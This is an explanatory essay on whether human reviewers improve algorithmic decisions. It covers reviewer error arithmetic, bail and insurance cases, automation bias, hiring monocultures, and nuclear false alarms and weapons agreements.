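A reviewer who corrects 70 per cent of an algorithm's mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct results has a ratio of 35 between the two rates. If the algorithm is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, she needs a ratio above 9 to correct more mistakes than she introduces. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 70 mistakes and introduces 18. If a new version is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, she needs a ratio above 99. Although she is as careful as before, she now corrects 7 mistakes and introduces about 20.

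The reviewer may still be worth having if the mistakes she corrects are worse than the ones she introduces. With the better algorithm, the mistakes she corrects would have to be about 2.8 times as bad (99/35). If wrongly refusing a disabled person is much worse than wrongly paying someone who isn't disabled, the agency could let her overturn only refusals. But it can't assume that a reviewer who helped with an old algorithm will help with its replacement.

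### Recommendations as protection for judges

People may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Kentucky's bail judges already had a risk tool when a 2011 law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could still override it. Albright compared defendants who received this recommendation with those who didn't, before and after the change, and found that the recommendation made judges more lenient. The risk score had not changed, so she attributes the effect to the recommendation.

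She suggests that the state's recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but if they jail someone who would have behaved well, nobody can see the mistake. If the state recommended release, judges can say that they followed its advice.

The earlier calculation for bail can include this. Let *D* be the harm of detaining someone, *H* the harm if he commits a crime, and *B* the blame the judge expects for having released him, all measured on the same scale. A judge who cares about all three will release him only if his risk *p* satisfies:

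*p* < *D*/(*H* + *B*)

Suppose *D* is 1 and both *H* and *B* are 4. She releases people with a risk below 12.5 per cent. If a recommendation to release reduces *B* to 1, her threshold rises to 20 per cent. She will now release a man with a 15 per cent risk whom she would have detained before, although she has learned nothing new about him.

This isn't necessarily a bad result, because her threshold would be 25 per cent without any blame. The recommendation has moved her decision closer to what the public's interests alone would justify. But a recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect by increasing the blame for releasing someone against advice. Albright's results are consistent with this explanation, though court records can't show what a judge was worried about.

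### Care estimates with targets for staff

Employers can penalise disagreement more directly. naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The software compared each patient with records of earlier ones, using facts such as age, diagnosis and physical ability. The patients had private plans under Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65, and the insurer decided how long to pay for their care.

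Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023) investigated the company for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, they report that managers told staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's estimates. In 2023 the target became 1 per cent, which is less than five hours on an estimate of 20 days. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

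UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to decide what to pay for. It describes the software as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that doctors decided when to refuse payment under Medicare's rules. Both accounts could be partly right, because a doctor could sign every refusal while the software's estimate determined which patients' files reached her and when.

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family paid for his care for about a year until he died. The families allege that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was usually wrong but used it in place of doctors' judgement.

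No court has found these allegations true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let the families continue with claims that the company had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. At that stage, a judge has to assume the facts in the complaint are correct.

The complaint's best-known figure is a 90 per cent error rate for the algorithm, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. But only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to the same complaint. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which are little guide to the other 99,800 refusals. Patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and they may send new evidence. Federal inspectors examined a random sample of refusals issued in June 2019 by 15 large Medicare insurers and concluded that 13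 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. Their sample covered many kinds of care and didn't test nH Predict, but it shows how misleading appeals can be as a measure of error.

Investigators for a United States Senate subcommittee reported in 2024, from UnitedHealth's own records, that the company's refusal rate for care after hospital had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise doesn't show that nH Predict caused the refusals, which mostly concerned whether to start care, not when to stop it. The targets are more relevant to the final say. If STAT's account is accurate, a case manager who thought a patient needed another week had the information to disagree with the software, but the targets gave them a strong personal reason not to.

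### Human oversight as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green (2022) thinks governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require.

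His second objection is that the policies can make matters worse. Because an official is supposed to correct a tool's mistakes, an agency may adopt one that would be unacceptable on its own. If the official doesn't correct them, the public is left with a bad tool and no safeguard, and the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the official.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice.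 They made serious errors, but the way airlines used automation had made those errors more likely.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, also fits her description. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Accident investigators found that this was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against drivers becoming inattentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had the power to brake, so she wasn't blameless, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and could have changed how she did it.

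Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for a decision before using it, and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but it relies on their evidence being good. A short laboratory test might not show how reviewers will behave after a year of routine cases.

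### What makes people review properly

Green's criticism is strongest against policies that only require a person to be involved. Reviewers may do better if the institution gives them time, information of their own and a reason to disagree when the algorithm is wrong. There is some evidence for each.

Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the benefits agency's algorithm refuses 4,000 claims a year. Spending half an hour reviewing each refusal would take 2,000 hours, somewhat more than one full-time job. Spending one minute on each would take 67 hours. An agency that budgets for 67 hours shouldn't claim to provide half-hour reviews. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that giving people more time made them less likely to stick to an AI system's wrong suggestion. If the agency doesn't have enough staff time to spend half an hour on every refusal, it could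 review fewer cases and spend half an hour on each.

Reviewers also need evidence that didn't come from the algorithm. The child protection workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, could check its scores against the caller's account and the family's records. The warehouse reviewer can see only the faulty scanner's count.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can also help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. *To Trust or to Think* reports that people were less likely to accept wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when they received it with an explanation. They also liked these methods less, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy difficult thinking. An institution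 that chose the procedure its staff preferred might therefore end up with a less effective one.

The incentives supervisors set matter as much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. naviHealth, by contrast, reportedly held staff to a target for how closely they matched the software.

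Practice with failures can keep reviewers alert. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained people to use a system that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support plant. People who had seen the system make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on each answer made people better at finding rare targets afterwards.

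An institution can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by inserting cases with known errors into their ordinary work, as airports do when they project images of imaginary weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Test cases also help to interpret override rates, which are easy to count but don't show whether reviewers override the right results. Suppose reviewers in two offices each override 2 per cent of results. In the first office, the algorithm is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewers choose which results to override almost at random. If the institution inserts 50 errors in each office, reviewers in the first should catch nearly all of them and reviewers in the second about one.

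Test cases only measure whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to insert. To find other errors, the institution could take a random sample of finished cases, including many in which the reviewer agreed with the algorithm, and have someone investigate them without seeing either result. If the investigator finds that 14 of 200 approved refusals were wrong, the true error rate for approved refusals is probably between about 4 and 11 per cent. The institution can then estimate *e*, *h* and *f* for its own staff and find out whether their review corrects more mistakes than it adds.

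These experiments were mostly short, and many used students or online volunteers. In the randomised trial in child protection, children had fewer injuries when workers saw a risk score. That result is more encouraging because it came from real cases, but the trial didn't test which features of the workers' job contributed to it. An agency could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to receive more time, the claimant's phone number or regular test cases, then comparing how many wrongful refusals each group corrects.

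## Do irreversible harm and repeated errors change the answer?

An average error rate counts ten mistakes about ten people the same as ten mistakes about one person. It also counts a reversible mistake the same as an irreversible one. Some critics of algorithms think these differences justify keeping people in charge even where an algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

### Five employers and one algorithm

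Suppose five managers at different firms each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent. Now suppose the five firms buy the same algorithm, which wrongly rejects only 10 per cent. It gives every firm the same answer about her, so all five reject her 10 per cent of the time. If 10,000 good applicants each apply to all five firms, the totals are:

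| Who decides | Wrong rejections | Applicants rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent managers | 10,000 | About 3 |
| One shared algorithm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The algorithm halves the number of mistakes, but they all fall on the same 1,000 people.

Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that it can also harm employers. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate in turn. Each firm does better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, the average quality of the two people they hire can fall, because two independent rankings contain more information than one.

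Firms that buy decision tools from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same answer everywhere, and suggests that it increases when systems share components, as when two hiring tools use the same language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in simulations that somewhat more applicants got no interviews when every firm used one company's models, or when every firm used the latest models, than when firms chose models at random.

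### Real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used algorithms from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10 per cent from all four. Of those who applied for ten, they rejected 4 per cent from all ten. The algorithms rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. Independent decisions at that rate would have rejected roughly 3 per cent of people from all four positions and 0.02 per cent from all ten. The difference arose partly because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days.

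The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which used a mixture of people and algorithms. The share of applicants rejected by every company in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally attractive to employers, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of it, so some of the people the algorithms repeatedly rejected may have been unsuitable.

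When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. An applicant would still have to apply for about 25 positions to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### Shared prejudice and a fixed number of jobs

Human mistakes aren't independent either. Suppose one good applicant in ten has a foreign-sounding name. The five managers each wrongly reject 65 per cent of these applicants and 15 per cent of the others, so their average error rate is still 20 per cent. About 1.2 per cent of good applicants now get rejected by all five managers, and nearly all of them have foreign-sounding names. Among good applicants with foreign-sounding names, the share rejected by all five is 11.6 per cent (0.65⁵). A shared algorithm that wrongly rejected 10 per cent of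 every group would shut out slightly fewer of them.

The five-employer example also leaves out the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm that can't get its first choice hires the next person on the list, so one rejection doesn't necessarily lead to rejection everywhere. A shared algorithm therefore affects who goes without a job more than how many people do.

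This reply is good for jobs but weaker for bail or disability benefit, where an institution can approve everyone who qualifies. A benefit claimant also has no other agency to apply to. If the agency's rule misses her illness, it will miss it every time she applies, so she needs an appeal that uses a different method.

Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness is an example.

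But someone has to check each position separately, because overall figures can hide disparities. Across all positions, the pymetrics algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues checked individual positions, about one in ten had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, with a gap too large to put down to chance. An applicant who knows only about her own rejections couldn't discover this.

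Employers can reduce the damage without giving a person the final say on every application. Suppose each of the five firms has a manager read a random tenth of the applications that the shared algorithm rejects, and these managers independently recognise good applicants 80 per cent of the time. A wrongly rejected applicant then has an 8 per cent chance of having the decision reversed at each firm, and a 34 per cent chance of having it reversed at one or more of them (1 − 0.92⁵). The share of good applicants whom all five reject falls from 10 to 6.6 per cent. The firms would also learn from the sample what kind of good applicant the algorithm wrongly rejects.

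### What it is worth to wait

When an action can't be undone, waiting can be worthwhile even if the action is probably right. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

Suppose a surgeon thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an infection in a patient's leg will kill him unless she amputates. A reliable test will settle the question tomorrow. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, an unnecessary amputation does a harm of 40 and a preventable death a harm of 100. If she had to make a final choice today, she would amputate, because amputating has an expected harm of 0.2 × 40 = 8 and leaving the leg has one of 0.8 × 100 = 80. But if a day's delay adds a harm of 5 when the infection is dangerous, waiting for the test has an expected harm of 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is 4 less than amputating today.

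With a faster infection, the delay itself may kill the patient. If waiting a day adds a harm of 20, its expected harm is 16, and she should operate now. In general, let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *d* the harm that delay adds if it is, and *L* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Waiting for a reliable answer is better than acting at once only if:

*p* × *d* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

Software can also wait for a second test, so this calculation doesn't require a human decision-maker. A person improves the decision only if she uses the time to get information the software doesn't have, or notices a reason for doubt that its designers missed.

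Irreversibility also doesn't help much in settling who should have the final say if both possible mistakes are permanent. A judge deciding on bail might needlessly jail a man for a month or release someone who then commits an assault, and neither harm can be undone. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, both may die while doctors wait to choose.

### The false alarm of 1983

Nuclear warning is the best-known case for letting a person question a machine's warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. A siren sounded, and the system reported an American missile launch, then four more.

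Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet radars gave the country's leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the warning system that year, were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. The alarm probably went off because the sun, the satellite and an American missile field had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

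Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he was "only 50/50".

He may not have prevented a war. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the same reporters that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before retaliating. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that the alert went up the chain of command automatically and that nobody would have launched anything because of it. But RFE/RL quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer, who thought the danger was that Soviet leaders feared an American attack enough to strike first.

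Even if Petrov did prevent a war, one case can't show that officers generally judge better than warning systems, especially a case we remember because he was right. To compare officers with machines, we would need to know how often officers dismiss real attacks, and there have been none to test them on. Earlier that month, human judgement didn't stop Soviet fighters from shooting down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule to distrust any report of only a few missiles. But nobody had done so, and the rule would fail if an attack began with a few missiles.

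### The faulty chip of 1980

American officers faced similar alarms in June 1980. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs them from declassified documents. On 3 June a display at the bomber command showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to go to their planes and start the engines. The officers could see direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, but the alert still lasted 33 minutes. The cause was a faulty 47-cent chip. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

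Podvig concludes that having a person involved guarantees very little, because officers follow checklists and take the displays seriously. The first steps, such as starting aircraft engines, could be reversed, unlike a missile launch, and this helped keep the mistake from becoming a disaster.

The record of false alarms is a better reason to doubt a warning than Petrov's intuition. American commanders told Senate investigators that their equipment sent false information two or three times a year. Suppose there were two false alarms a year and a 1 per cent annual chance of a surprise attack, which the system would always detect. Over 200 years, we would expect 400 false alarms and two real ones. An officer who dismissed half of all alarms at random would stop 200 false alarms for each real attack he missed. So it can make sense to let an officer stop a launch even if he can't tell false alarms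 from real ones, though the argument is weaker in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely.

A second source of evidence is more useful than a random veto. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause a false alarm on both at once. If two systems each report a false attack on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on the same night about once in 2,700 years. Waiting for radar gives similar protection, but it takes about half of the 30 minutes. An officer who looks only at the first satellite's display adds much less protection, because he will see the same false launches.

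### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House (2024) gave the agreement one sentence in its summary of their meeting in Lima, and Dawn reports that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in a briefing published by the White House that the two countries had never said this together before. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), he also said that neither country had seemed about to hand the decision to AI.

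The sentence doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it. It also covers only the decision, while the mistakes of 1980 and 1983 began in the systems that gave people their information. In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems themselves. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted for it and 9, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against.

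Governments have made less progress on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes these as systems that select targets and apply force based on sensor data instead of human input. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further talks on them. But the main negotiations take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal.

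On 21 November 2026 those members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. So at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically covers these weapons. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a campaigner who called the result "pushing the can down the road". The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement.

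The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports the ICRC's regret that the conference didn't start treaty negotiations immediately. The ICRC's distinction between weapons to ban and weapons to restrict fits the calculation about waiting fairly well. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the ship could be sunk if each shot needs approval. Killing the wrong person can't be undone, but someone hunting a suspected fighter can more often hold fire and look again.

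### A veto, a decision or a delay

If an algorithm's recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, an officer who is tired or trusts the machine too readily can let a disaster happen by doing nothing. A veto is therefore too weak a safeguard for launching nuclear weapons. Independent systems should have to confirm an enemy attack, and a person should then have to approve the launch. Anyone responsible for a step in the launch should also be able to stop it. These safeguards make a wrongful launch less likely but slow the response to a real attack, which is a reasonable trade if the country can still retaliate later.

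Few decisions are like this. In most, an institution can make the first step reversible and use the time to check. The warehouse whose scanner missed ten parcels could suspend the packer on full pay for a week while someone tests the scanner. A benefits agency could keep paying an existing claimant until it has heard her appeal, although it would also pay some people who turn out not to qualify. The check could be a human review, a second test or a different algorithm, depending on which is most likely to catch the mistake.

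When there is no time to check, people have to decide earlier. The ship's crew can decide where and when its guns may fire automatically, switch them off near airliners' routes, and keep the power to stop them. The crew don't have to approve each shot, but they are responsible for the conditions under which the guns can fire automatically.
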